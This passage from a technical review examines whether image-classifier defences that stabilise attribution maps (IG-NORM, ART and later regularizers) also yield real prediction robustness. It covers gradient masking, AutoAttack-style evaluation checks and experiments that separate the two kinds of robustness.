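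An attack that misses fragile pictures can distort comparisons between networks more than it distorts single figures. Suppose one network scores 52% and another 44%, but the attack's misses inflate the first score by 10 points and the second by only 1. The true figures are then 42% and 43%, so the second network is slightly more robust. A claim that one network matches or beats another therefore requires an attack that works about equally well on both.

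### How gradients mislead an attack

Overconfidence is one cause of gradient masking. If a picture has logits 2, 1 and 0, multiplying the weights and biases of the last layer by 100 changes them to 200, 100 and 0. Every prediction stays the same, so the same adversarial pictures still fool the model. But the probability of the strongest wrong class falls from 0.24 to about $4 \times 10^{-44}$. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks with that probability, and 32-bit arithmetic often rounds such small numbers to zero. PGD moves each pixel by the sign of the gradient, so a zero gradient leaves the picture unchanged.

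A ripple too small to affect predictions can do the same. Suppose that a classifier with one input has the margin

$$m(x) = 0.2 - x + 0.001\sin(1000x),$$

and that the input to attack is $x = 0$. The margin turns negative near $x = 0.2$, so a budget of 0.3 is more than enough to change the class. But the slope at $x = 0$ is $-1 + \cos(0) = 0$, and PGD doesn't move from there. A random start solves the problem in this example, because the slope is negative almost everywhere else. So does estimating the slope from two margins some distance apart. The values at $x = -0.01$ and $x = 0.01$ give a slope of −1.05, which points the attack in the right direction.

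This is why gradient penalties deserve special suspicion. They reward small or stable gradients, and masking is one way to produce them. An input-gradient penalty at $x = 0$ would be zero for the rippled classifier, even though the classifier is as fragile as it would be without the ripple.

IG-NORM and ART search for harmful perturbations during training, which makes misleading gradients less likely but doesn't rule them out. This search follows gradients too. If they are misleading, it finds only harmless images, the computed penalty is small, and training doesn't correct the network.

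### The checks that became standard

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single conference. Seven relied on gradients that misled attacks, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. The paper lists several warning signs:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an attack with many steps.
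- An attack without access to the network's gradients succeeds more often than one with access.
- Random search finds adversarial pictures where the gradient attack found none.
- A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful, or accuracy stays above chance when the budget is unlimited.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) turned this experience into a checklist, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They ask researchers to show that running the attack for more steps no longer helps it, to try gradient-free and transfer attacks, and above all to design an attack for the specific defence being tested. A transfer attack computes the perturbation on one network and tests it on another.

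Croce and Hein (2020) standardized part of this testing with AutoAttack, introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Two of its four attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. FAB searches for the smallest perturbation that crosses the decision boundary. Square changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help the attack, using only the network's outputs.

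One of the PGD versions replaces cross-entropy with a loss based on differences between logits. In its simplest form this is

$$-\frac{f_y - \max_{j \ne y} f_j}{f_{(1)} - f_{(3)}},$$

where $f_{(1)}$ and $f_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. For a picture of the first class, the logits 2, 1 and 0 give −0.5, and so do 200, 100 and 0. Multiplying the logits therefore no longer hides the gradient.

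Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models and found lower accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case, often by more than 10 points. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was about 3 points lower than reported.

The test also included two of the gradient-based methods relevant to ART. CURE, which penalizes curvature, fell from 41.4% accuracy to about 38.5%, a loss similar to that of adversarial training. JARN, which trains gradients to look like pictures, fell from 15.5% to below 1%. So a penalty on gradients can produce real robustness or almost none, and PGD-20 accuracy alone doesn't show which.

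AutoAttack is a minimum test of robustness, because it isn't tailored to the defence it attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose authors had already tried to design attacks against their own methods.

By 2026, papers mainly about other subjects were also using these checks. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, study defences that stop an attacker from reconstructing the faces a network was trained on. To measure how these defences affect prediction robustness, they count a picture as correct only if the network still classifies it correctly under each of the four AutoAttack attacks. They also report the result of each attack separately.

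They found accuracies of about 0% with and without the defences at a budget of 0.031 (roughly 8/255), so they repeated the attacks at three smaller budgets. At 0.0005, an ordinary ResNet-152 kept 89.9% accuracy, while the same architecture with one of the defences fell to 0%. This 90-point difference would not have shown up in a test at 8/255 alone.

### IG-NORM and IG-SUM-NORM

On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Chen and colleagues attacked with 100 PGD steps from a random start, changing a pixel by 0.01 at each step. On MNIST, where the budget is 0.3, a pixel needs 60 steps to cross its permitted range, so the attack had enough steps to reach any point. On the traffic signs and flowers they used 40 PGD steps, and they mention no random start for this test, although their training attack had one. Without a random start, an attack begins at the unperturbed image, which is a poor starting point because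 a confident network's loss gradient is often smallest there.

The fixed step size also limits the attack. If it starts from the original picture and changes each pixel by 2 per step, it can usually reach only the nine even offsets from −8 to 8, no matter how many steps it takes. Auto-PGD avoids this by reducing its step size when it stops making progress.

Chen and colleagues put more effort into attacking attribution maps than into attacking predictions. The attribution attack's results varied between runs on a GPU, so they ran it three times on each picture and kept the most damaging result. They describe no restarts for PGD, the attack on predictions.

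These tests make it unlikely that the networks resist only very short attacks. They don't rule out most other forms of gradient masking, because the paper reports no attacks with a second loss and no targeted, transfer or gradient-free attacks. On MNIST this gap also affects the baseline. Mądry and colleagues found that their robust MNIST network had learned to threshold its input, so small changes to a pixel often have no effect. A gradient attack gets no signal in these flat regions, but an attack that tries large changes can cross them.

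Chen and colleagues complain that the attribution penalty was still much larger than the ordinary loss when training ended, which counts against severe gradient masking. If masking had made the training attack fail, the attack would have returned harmless perturbations and the penalty would have looked small. Instead, the attack was evidently still finding perturbations that changed the attributions a lot.

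#### Unstable results on MNIST

To choose the number of segments for the IG integral, Chen and colleagues trained ten IG-NORM networks on MNIST, using between 10 and 100 segments in the parameter update. Natural accuracy stayed between 98.54% and 98.80%. Adversarial accuracy ranged from 73.41% with 40 segments to 89.36% with 100, with no clear trend in between. Its standard deviation across the ten networks was 5.3 points.

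IG-NORM's published figure of 81.43% on MNIST is for 50 segments, the setting with the best attribution robustness. It is 11 points below adversarial training, but the network with 100 segments is only 3 points below. The size of the gap is therefore quite uncertain, even under the original attack.

The two networks with the highest adversarial accuracy had the lowest top-100 intersections, 63.55% and 59.70%. We would expect the opposite if more stable attributions made predictions more robust. The differences in adversarial accuracy could come from training or from different degrees of masking. Running a gradient-free attack on all ten networks would help distinguish these explanations, since masked networks should lose much more accuracy than the others.

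#### Why does the ordinary traffic-sign network survive?

The undefended GTSRB networks in Chen et al. and Singh et al. kept about 20% accuracy under attack, while undefended networks on the other datasets kept almost none.

Chen and colleagues note that their attribution attack is weak on GTSRB and suggest that the images have too few pixels for a budget of 8/255. Pixel count can't explain why predictions survived on GTSRB, because CIFAR-10 images have the same number of pixels, and 0% of predictions survived there with the same WideResNet architecture and attack settings.

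Traffic signs may be easier to tell apart, so that some of them lie further than 8/255 from any decision boundary. Or the attack may have been too weak. An ordinary network with 99.43% natural accuracy is probably extremely confident on most signs, and cross-entropy gradients are least reliable when a network is that confident. Repeating the attack with a logit-based loss and several random starts would show how much of the 20% reflects real robustness.

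Raising the budget to 128/255 would be an even simpler check. An attacker could then turn every sign the same uniform grey, so the best attack must reduce accuracy to that of a constant guess. If accuracy under PGD stayed much higher, the attack would be failing.

If the attack on the ordinary network was too weak, correcting its accuracy would not change the earlier comparison much. On GTSRB, IG-NORM achieved 87% of the improvement that adversarial training did. That share rises to 90% if the ordinary network's true accuracy under attack is 0% and the accuracies reported for the IG-NORM and adversarially trained networks are right. The larger concern is that the same attack produced those two accuracies.

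### ART

Singh and colleagues ran three further kinds of test on CIFAR-10 to rule out gradient masking, citing both the 2018 paper and the 2019 checklist.

#### More steps

ART's accuracy was 37.73% after 20 PGD steps, 37.58% after 40, 37.42% after 100 and 37.18% after 500. Going from 40 to 500 steps made the model misclassify only 40 more of the 10,000 test pictures. The paper gives a second figure for the 40-step attack, 37.50%, so about 8 of those 40 may come from variation between evaluations.

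PGD has therefore converged on this network, unlike on JARN, where doubling the steps from 10 to 20 still removed nearly half of the remaining accuracy. But convergence shows only that more steps of this attack would gain little with this loss. In the rippled example, PGD started at $x = 0$ would also give the same result after 40 steps as after 500.

#### A gradient-free attack

SPSA estimates the gradient from the network's outputs. It shifts each pixel up or down at random by a small amount, applies the opposite shifts to the original image, and compares the two losses. Averaging over many random patterns gives a gradient estimate that can capture the overall slope of the loss despite small fluctuations.

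ART kept 44.7% accuracy under SPSA on 1,000 random test images, with a standard error of about 1.6 points. This is clearly above its 37.58% accuracy under PGD. If gradient masking were severe, SPSA should have lowered accuracy more than PGD did.

How much this proves depends on the strength of the SPSA attack, and Singh and colleagues don't give its settings. For a picture with 3,072 colour values, averaging $n$ random patterns gives an estimate whose cosine with the true gradient is roughly

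$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 3071/n}} .$$

That is 0.2 for 128 patterns and 0.63 for 2,048. An SPSA attack with too little compute could leave 44.7% of the pictures correctly classified even if a stronger one would cause many more to be misclassified. The paper gives no SPSA figure for the adversarially trained network, which would have been a useful comparison.

The paper also does not report how many pictures survive both attacks. The worst-case accuracy is at most 37.58%, and it is lower if SPSA succeeded on any pictures where PGD failed.

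#### Transfer attacks

The transfer experiment is more informative because it covers all three networks. Each row of the table is a network under attack, and each column is the network used to compute the PGD perturbations.

| Accuracy under attack | Made on ordinary network | Made on adversarially trained network | Made on ART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.00% | 80.35% | 49.09% |
| Adversarially trained network | 86.44% | 44.07% | 71.34% |
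| ART | 88.45% | 72.72% | 37.58% |

ART keeps 72.72% accuracy against perturbations made on the adversarially trained network, nearly twice its accuracy under direct attack. If ART's own gradients were badly misleading, these transferred perturbations should fool it more often than the direct ones do.

The results in the top row are a second reason to trust ART's gradients. Perturbations made on ART cut the ordinary network's accuracy from 95.26% to 49.09%, while those made on the adversarially trained network cut it only to 80.35%. ART's gradients evidently lead to changes that also affect other networks.

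Milder masking is still possible. A second ART network, trained independently, would probably be a better source of transfer attacks than either of the two networks Singh and colleagues used, because networks trained the same way tend to share weaknesses.

#### Softplus and ReLU

An attack designed for ART would start from its unusual mixture of activation functions. Singh and colleagues compute the alignment loss with ReLU replaced by

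$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{\log(1 + e^{\beta z})}{\beta}, \qquad \beta = 50,$$

but they compute the classification loss with ordinary ReLU. The two functions differ by at most 0.014, at $z = 0$. Their slopes differ more, because the slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at that point while that of softplus passes smoothly through 0.5.

Training therefore aligns the gradients of a smoothed (softplus) copy of the network, while users get the ReLU version. Over 28 layers, many small differences in slope could make the ReLU gradients noticeably rougher than the smoothed ones. PGD on the ReLU network would then follow needlessly noisy gradients. An attacker could avoid this by taking the gradients from the softplus copy and testing the resulting images on the ReLU network, as Ghorbani and colleagues did for attribution maps. This requires no new training and would be a natural first adaptive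 attack.

#### What the extra tests do not cover

The paper reports results for SPSA, transferred perturbations and attacks with more steps only for standard ART on CIFAR-10. For SVHN, the traffic signs and the flowers, it reports only PGD-40.

The same is true of the variant with the classification loss in its attack. The paper's strongest claim is that this variant beat adversarial training on CIFAR-10, but that claim has the weakest evidence because the tests of standard ART don't carry over to the variant. The attack used in its training finds different images, and the resulting attribution maps are less stable.

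### The later regularizers

Sarkar and colleagues used the PGD settings from the 2019 study, with 100 steps on the MNIST datasets and 40 on the others, and report no other kind of prediction attack. Using the same attack makes their figures comparable with the earlier ones, but any weakness in that attack also affects their results.

Both penalties use IG maps of the softmax probability instead of the logit. When the network is very confident, small changes to the picture leave this probability close to 1, so the attributions hardly change either. A network could therefore lower the penalty on attribution change by scaling up its logits, which would also hide the cross-entropy gradient from PGD. Training on perturbed pictures discourages this because a confident mistake produces a high loss, but only if the training attack finds the mistakes. An attack loss based on logit differences would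 test for the problem directly.

Sarkar and colleagues also trained networks with only one of their two penalties, using the same attack during training. On the flower pictures, adversarial accuracy was 49.26% with the contrastive penalty alone, 50.00% with the penalty on attribution change alone and 51.47% with both. The test set has 136 pictures, so these are 67, 68 and 70 correct answers. These differences are little evidence that either penalty explains the method's lead over adversarial training.

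Boopathy and colleagues' claim needs testing at more than one perturbation budget. They report the clearest advantage over adversarial training against large perturbations, but gradient masking can produce the same pattern. When a network's gradients don't lead an attack to adversarial examples, a larger budget helps the attack little, so measured accuracy falls slowly as the budget grows. Running AutoAttack at every budget, up to one where accuracy must fall to chance, would distinguish a real advantage from masking.

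### Which claims hold up

| Check on the attribution-robust network | IG-NORM and IG-SUM-NORM | ART on CIFAR-10 | ART with the classification loss in its attack | CACR + WACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD steps | 100 or 40 | 20, 40, 100 and 500 | 40 | 100 or 40 |
| Gradient-free attack | none reported | SPSA, 1,000 pictures | none reported | none reported |
| Transfer attack | none reported | from two networks | none reported | none reported |
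| Second loss or targeted attack | none reported | none reported | none reported | none reported |
| Attack designed for the defence | none reported | none reported | none reported | none reported |
| AutoAttack | none reported | none reported | none reported | none reported |

The claim that ART makes CIFAR-10 predictions substantially more robust than ordinary training does is credible. Three different kinds of test support it, and the networks that Ganz and colleagues trained only for aligned gradients kept some of their accuracy even under AutoAttack. The robustness figure reported for ART could still be several points too high.

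IG-NORM, IG-SUM-NORM and the method of Sarkar and colleagues probably produce real robustness too. Their objectives, which all include the loss on perturbed pictures in some form, are stronger evidence for this than their test results. How much robustness they produce is much less certain.

None of the claims to match or beat adversarial training has been established. The ART variant's lead of 8.24 points would disappear if a stronger attack lowered its accuracy by that much more than it lowered the adversarially trained network's, and Croce and Hein found many defences that lost over 10 points. The leads on the flowers are at most 13 photographs, so a better attack could erase them by causing only a few more misclassifications. Singh and colleagues and Chen and colleagues have published their code. Retraining their networks and running AutoAttack on them and on the adversarially trained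 baselines would settle most of these questions.

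## The reverse measurement: attribution stability of adversarially trained models

Adversarial training also makes attribution maps more stable, although its loss contains no attribution term. Chen et al. and Singh et al. measured this on eight combinations of dataset and network. In seven, the adversarially trained network had a higher top-$k$ intersection than the normally trained one.

Each cell gives the top-$k$ intersection in per cent, then Kendall's correlation, between the IG maps before and after an attribution attack. The value of $k$ is 1,000 for the flowers and 100 for the rest.

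| Data and network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | IG-NORM | IG-SUM-NORM | ART | CACR + WACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional | 46.61 / 0.176 | 62.56 / 0.242 | 71.36 / 0.284 | 72.45 / 0.311 | – | 81.00 / 0.349 |
| Fashion-MNIST, small convolutional | 39.01 / 0.461 | 46.12 / 0.625 | 59.22 / 0.617 | 72.08 / 0.675 | – | 81.50 / 0.722 |
| GTSRB, small residual | 54.16 / 0.679 | 68.85 / 0.752 | 74.81 / 0.756 | 74.04 / 0.768 | – | 77.15 / 0.789 |
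| GTSRB, WideResNet-28-10 | 68.74 / 0.765 | 86.13 / 0.884 | – | – | 91.96 / 0.893 | 92.14 / 0.950 |
| Flower, small residual | 8.12 / 0.498 | 55.87 / 0.778 | 64.68 / 0.759 | 66.33 / 0.797 | – | 69.50 / 0.812 |
| Flower, WideResNet-28-10 | 38.22 / 0.564 | 80.84 / 0.841 | – | – | 79.84 / 0.849 | 95.50 / 0.977 |
| SVHN, WideResNet-40-2 | 60.43 / 0.565 | 39.67 / 0.556 | – | – | 61.37 / 0.726 | – |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 40.25 / 0.492 | 69.00 / 0.723 | – | – | 92.90 / 0.918 | – |

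The intersection rose most on the flower photographs with the small network, from 8.12% to 55.87%. A flower map has 16,384 pixels, so two unrelated maps would share about 6% of their top 1,000 by chance. The attack therefore replaced nearly all of the ordinary network's top pixels. On Fashion-MNIST, adversarial training raised the intersection by only 7.11 points.

Chen and colleagues write that their models consistently have more robust attributions than adversarially trained models. This is true of all their top-$k$ scores, but IG-NORM has a lower Kendall's correlation than adversarial training on both Fashion-MNIST and the flower dataset.

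### The effect of the network

When all three methods used the same small network, adversarial training had a lower top-$k$ intersection on both GTSRB and the flowers than IG-NORM and IG-SUM-NORM, the 2019 methods that train for stable attributions. It appears to beat them in Singh and colleagues' table, but that table again compares WideResNets with the small networks of 2019. There, adversarial training's intersection is 86.13% on GTSRB, compared with 74.81% for IG-NORM and 74.04% for IG-SUM-NORM. On the flowers it is 80.84%, compared with 64.68% and 66.33%.

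Changing the network architecture can affect attribution stability as much as adversarial training. On GTSRB, the ordinarily trained WideResNet scored 68.74%, and the small adversarially trained network scored 68.85%. Sarkar and colleagues also conclude that the larger architecture makes attributions much more robust, though the training schedules differed too.

ART and adversarial training used the same architecture, so their scores are easier to compare. ART's intersection was much higher on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and somewhat higher on GTSRB. On the flower dataset, adversarial training's intersection was one point higher, which means little with at most 136 test images. ART's Kendall's correlation was slightly higher there.

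### Sparser maps

In *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018) ask whether adversarial training makes attributions both more stable and sparser, meaning that fewer features receive a significant score. For one-layer networks, they prove an equivalence between training for stable explanations and adversarial training, as Chen and colleagues do in Theorem 3; the two papers share three authors. The 2018 paper's experiments on deep networks test only whether attributions become sparser.

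Their theory explains why weak features disappear in a one-layer network. Each step of adversarial training changes the weight $w_i$ of feature $i$ by an amount proportional to

$$y x_i - \epsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(w_i),$$

where $y$ is the label, $+1$ or $-1$. The average of $yx_i$ over the data measures how closely the feature tracks the label. Suppose this average is 0.03 for a weak feature with a positive weight, and the budget is 0.1. The expression is then −0.07 on average, so the weight tends to shrink towards zero. Ordinary training lacks the $\epsilon$ term and would tend to increase the weight. A strong feature with an average of 0.5 keeps growing under both kinds of training. In these networks a feature with zero weight also has zero attribution, so the IG map becomes sparser as well.

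Convolutional networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST showed the same effect, with little or no loss of natural accuracy. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights worked almost as well as adversarial training for logistic regression, but much less well for the convolutional networks. So sparse maps in deep networks don't seem to come simply from sparse weights.

Adversarial training thus changes what the maps show, as well as how stable they are. Sarkar and colleagues compared the attributions of an adversarially trained network with those of an ordinary one and found a Spearman rank correlation of 0.98 on MNIST but only 0.72 on the flowers. The correlations for their own method were 0.996 and 0.90. They treat a high correlation as a sign of a good map, but if adversarial training has taught a network to ignore weak features, its map should differ from the ordinary network's.

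### The SVHN exception

On SVHN, adversarial training lowered the top-100 intersection from 60.43% to 39.67%. Singh and colleagues don't comment on this drop. They averaged each score over 1,000 test images, so the standard error of the difference is at most about 2.2 points. The choice of images therefore can't explain a drop of 21 points. An unlucky training run might explain it, since the table has only one score per method.

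Kendall's correlation fell only slightly, from 0.565 to 0.556, but adversarial training raised it by 0.07 to 0.28 in the other seven comparisons.

Top-100 intersection and Kendall's correlation can diverge because Kendall's correlation depends mostly on pixels outside the top 100. A 32 by 32 map has 523,776 pairs of pixels, and 81% of them include no top-100 pixel. Suppose an attack swaps the 60 pixels ranked 41 to 100 with the 60 ranked 101 to 160, keeping the order within each group. The top-100 intersection falls to 40%, but only 3,600 pairs change order, so Kendall's correlation is still 0.986.

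Sparser maps could make such swaps easier. If only 60 pixels have substantial scores, the other 40 places in the top 100 go to pixels with scores near zero, which a small perturbation can reorder. Nobody has shown that this happened on SVHN, but it would be easy to check by recomputing the intersection for the top 20 pixels. If sparseness is the cause, much of the drop should disappear.

The ordinary network's 60.43% may also be too high. It is 20 points above the ordinary network's score on CIFAR-10, where the images are the same size and the attack used the same settings. An attribution attack, like PGD, can fail to find the worst perturbation, which makes the maps look more stable than they are. Repeating the attack from several random starting points would test this.

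### Targeted attacks on the map

The attack behind these scores is designed only to make the new map differ from the old one. On CIFAR-10, Singh and colleagues also ran a targeted attack, which is designed to make a picture's map resemble that of another, randomly chosen picture. They compared the maps before and after the attack on 1,000 test pictures.

| CIFAR-10 | Top-$k$ intersection, untargeted | Top-$k$ intersection, targeted | Kendall's correlation, untargeted | Kendall's correlation, targeted |
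|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 69.00% | 31.81% | 0.723 | 0.363 |
| ART | 92.90% | 70.64% | 0.918 | 0.648 |

ART's lead in top-$k$ intersection grew from 24 points to 39. Much of the stability that adversarial training seemed to provide disappeared under the targeted attack, but how much of the gain remained is unknown because there is no figure for the ordinary network.

The targeted attack also did more damage than the untargeted one, which is odd because only the untargeted attack tries to maximise the difference between the maps. Singh and colleagues don't state the targeted attack's budget or number of steps, so it may have had a larger budget or more steps. If the settings were the same, the untargeted attack was far from finding the worst perturbation. The scores in the first table, which like adversarial accuracy are only upper estimates of robustness, may then be much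 too high.

### Do the measures exaggerate fragility?

The similarity measures may also introduce an error in the opposite direction. Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, argue that attributions are fragile mainly because of how researchers measure robustness and because a map can concentrate on one small region even when a picture has several important parts. They propose robustness measures that account for pixel location and attribution methods that spread the selected pixels more widely.

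Location matters because top-$k$ intersection counts only exact matches. Suppose the top 100 pixels form a 10-by-10 square and an attack shifts the whole square one pixel to the right. The intersection is 90%. If the 100 pixels are scattered so that no two are neighbours, the same shift reduces the intersection to zero, although the two maps would look almost identical to a person. Some of the ordinary networks' apparent fragility may therefore be due to such harmless shifts, and adversarial training may get credit for preventing them.

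Another problem is that the usual rule for choosing which perturbed images to compare requires the attack to preserve the predicted class but lets it change that class's logit. If the logit falls from 10 to 5, completeness requires the sum of the IG scores to fall by 5 as well. The measure may then count the change in the map as fragility, even though the map correctly followed a change in the output.

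*Rethinking Robustness* (2025) uses a stricter definition of similar inputs. A picture $\tilde{x}$ counts as similar to $x$ only if

$$|F_y(x) - F_y(\tilde{x})| \le c \quad \text{and} \quad \|\tilde{x} - x\|_2 \le \rho ,$$

where $F_y$ is the logit of the predicted class and $c$ and $\rho$ are chosen limits. This matters for adversarially trained networks because their outputs probably change less than an ordinary network's under the same perturbation. The standard score may therefore reward them partly for stable outputs rather than stable attributions. Scoring the networks again under this definition would separate the two, and adversarial training's advantage could well shrink.

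### Larger datasets and newer networks

The eight comparisons use small pictures and at most 43 classes, and the advantage may not extend to harder data. Kamath and colleagues found that adversarially trained models have more robust attributions on smaller datasets but lose this advantage on larger ones. This is the most important limit on the reverse effect, and it means that the early results may not hold for the large datasets on which people now train image classifiers.

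Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, tested newer networks on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. They attacked the gradient of the predicted class's log-probability and measured

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon}\ \left\|\frac{e(x)}{\|e(x)\|} - \frac{e(x+\delta)}{\|e(x+\delta)\|}\right\| - \gamma\,\|l(x) - l(x+\delta)\| ,$$

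where $e$ is the map and $l$ the list of log-probabilities. The first term depends only on the angle between the two maps. The second discourages the attack from changing the output, which partly deals with the problem of falling logits. A lower value means a more stable map.

Adversarial training lowered this sensitivity from 0.61 to 0.21 on a ResNet-50. If the second term is negligible, the angle between the maps fell from about 36 to 12 degrees. On ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, the sensitivity fell only from 0.11 to 0.08, or from about 6 to 5 degrees. Both decreases were statistically significant, but the transformer's gradient maps were already so stable that adversarial training could improve them only slightly.

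These networks were trained with a less compute-intensive form of adversarial training, which computes each perturbation from a single input gradient and also includes the loss on the clean image. Stronger adversarial training might have made the attributions more stable. But raising the learning rate alone reduced the ResNet-50's sensitivity to 0.10, so adversarial images aren't necessary for stable attribution maps.

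The results don't contradict Kamath and colleagues, because Imagenette is still a small dataset. Mehrpanah and colleagues leave ImageNet itself to future work.

They also found that methods for stabilising gradient maps often fail to stabilise attention maps, which users of transformers commonly read as explanations. An attention map shows how a layer divides a total weight of 1 among parts of the picture. If there are four parts and the layer can only produce weights close to 0.25, an attacker can hardly change the map. If the layer can put all its weight on one part, an attacker may be able to move that weight to another. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove a version of this using entropy, a measure of how evenly the layer spreads its weight. The lower the entropy the layer can reach, the larger the possible change in its map. Lower input curvature doesn't remove this limit, so attention maps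 may remain fragile even where adversarial training steadies a transformer's gradients.

### Why the exchange is unequal

One can compare the two directions by the share of the specialised method's gain that the other method achieves. On MNIST, for example, adversarial training raised the top-100 intersection by 15.95 points, 64% of IG-NORM's 24.75-point gain. Conversely, IG-NORM achieved 88% of adversarial training's gain in adversarial accuracy.

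| Attribution method and data | Adversarial training's share of the top-$k$ gain | Its share of the Kendall gain | Attribution method's share of the gain in adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG-NORM, MNIST | 64% | 61% | 88% |
| IG-NORM, Fashion-MNIST | 35% | 105% | 90% |
| IG-NORM, GTSRB | 71% | 95% | 87% |
| IG-NORM, Flower | 84% | 107% | 58% |
| ART, CIFAR-10 | 55% | 54% | 85% |
| ART, SVHN | below zero | below zero | 87% |
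| ART, GTSRB | 75% | 93% | 96% |
| ART, Flower | 102% | 97% | 47% |

When attribution stability is measured by top-$k$ intersection, attribution-robust training achieves more of the gain in prediction robustness than adversarial training does of the gain in attribution stability, on every dataset except the flowers. The two methods are closer under Kendall's correlation, where adversarial training achieves at least 93% of the gain in five of the eight comparisons. The difference is therefore clear only for the most important pixels. A user is most likely to look at these pixels, but top-$k$ intersection is also more sensitive to small shifts than Kendall's correlation.

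Much of the difference comes from what each method trains for. IG-NORM's penalty includes the loss on the perturbed image, and ART trains its classifier on perturbed images, so both train partly for robust predictions. Adversarial training has no corresponding term for attributions. The loss rises by 2 whether a perturbation produces positive attributions of 3 and negative ones of −1, or 12 and −10. Adversarial training therefore treats the two cases alike, while the IG-NORM penalty is 4 in the first and 22 in the second.

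Adversarial training still stabilises attribution maps to some extent, probably because it lowers the curvature of the loss, so the gradient changes less as the input moves. But its objective does not encourage further reductions in curvature once the predictions are robust.

The pattern reverses on the flower dataset. For IG-NORM, a likely reason is that Chen and colleagues used a smaller penalty weight there. A change of weight can't explain ART's 47%, because Singh and colleagues used the same weight on all their datasets.

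## Experiments that change one robustness and not the other

Training for one kind of robustness usually improves the other too, so comparing trained networks can't show whether stable attributions cause stable predictions or the same training happens to produce both. A more direct test is to change one kind of robustness and check whether the other changes too.

*Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2024; journal version December 2025) reports a test in which attribution robustness changed a lot while adversarial accuracy hardly changed. (The first author, Tiejin Chen, is not the Chen of the IG-NORM study.) The result is weaker than it looks, because the paper's score for attribution robustness depends heavily on what the attribution maps look like before any attack.

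### Distance to a target map

The score comes from a targeted attack, which perturbs one picture so that its attribution map resembles the map of another picture. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, designed the attack. It searches for the perturbation $\delta$ that minimises

$$\|I(x+\delta) - I(x_t)\|^2 + \gamma\,\|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\|^2 ,$$

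where $x_t$ is the target picture. The first term pulls the map towards the target and the second keeps the network's output where it was. On 100 ImageNet pictures per attribution method, the attack reproduced the target maps closely for all six methods tried. No predicted class changed, and the median change in the output was around 0.001.

Chen, Huang and colleagues call the remaining distance $\|I(x+\delta) - I(x_t)\|$ the explanation loss. A large loss after the attack means the attacker failed to reach the target, so they count a higher final loss as better attribution robustness. They also report the loss before the attack.

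Covering every ordered pair of CIFAR-10 test images would take nearly 100 million attacks, so they grouped the images into ten clusters using the features of an ordinary ResNet18 and kept the 15 images nearest each cluster's centre. These 150 images give 22,350 ordered pairs, and the score is the average over all of them.

### Turning up adversarial training

Their first experiment varies prediction robustness and observes the maps. It uses TRADES, a variant of adversarial training with the loss

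$$L(x) + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x^*)\big).$$

The second term measures how much the predicted probabilities on the perturbed picture $x^*$ differ from those on the original. With $\alpha = 0$ this is ordinary training, and a larger $\alpha$ puts more weight on stable predictions.

The table shows results for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, with losses in units of $10^{-7}$. The last column, which is not in the paper, is the final loss divided by the starting loss. This is the share of the original distance left after the attack.

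| $\alpha$ | Natural accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Starting loss | Final loss | Final / starting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.08% | 0.00% | 10.375 | 6.206 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 75.60% | 23.57% | 16.635 | 10.640 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 72.63% | 28.31% | 17.271 | 10.946 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 69.56% | 31.77% | 17.290 | 10.965 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 65.63% | 33.28% | 18.004 | 11.293 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 64.50% | 33.98% | 18.278 | 11.469 | 0.63 |
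| 10 | 60.26% | 34.87% | 18.643 | 11.592 | 0.62 |

Adversarial accuracy and final loss rise together at every step, which supports the usual belief in a link. But the starting loss also rises, and the attack removes 36% to 40% of the distance for every network. Chen, Huang and colleagues noticed part of this. They added random noise to the pictures and found that the explanation loss was no flatter around the inputs for robust networks than for the ordinary one. They concluded that the robust networks score better because their loss starts higher.

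### SEP

The second experiment changes the maps directly. SEP, short for "Separate Explanation robustness with PGD", adds a term to the adversarial training loss:

$$L(x^*) + \lambda\,\|I(x + \zeta) - I(x)\| .$$

Here $\zeta$ is random Gaussian noise. A positive $\lambda$ rewards maps that stay the same when noise is added, and a negative $\lambda$ rewards maps that change. In most experiments the attribution map was the input gradient multiplied by the input. The positive $\lambda$ was 50,000, and the negative $\lambda$ was −3,000 for the convolutional network and −1,900 for ResNet18.

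| CIFAR-10 | Natural accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Starting loss | Final loss | Final / starting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, ordinary | 81.32% | 0.00% | 13.982 | 6.130 | 0.44 |
| ResNet18, adversarial | 67.22% | 29.09% | 31.959 | 21.879 | 0.68 |
| ResNet18, positive SEP | 66.68% | 29.69% | 11.962 | 7.958 | 0.67 |
| ResNet18, negative SEP | 39.17% | 29.32% | 70.159 | 36.276 | 0.52 |
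| Convolutional, ordinary | 79.08% | 0.00% | 10.375 | 6.206 | 0.60 |
| Convolutional, adversarial | 64.85% | 35.11% | 16.913 | 6.906 | 0.41 |
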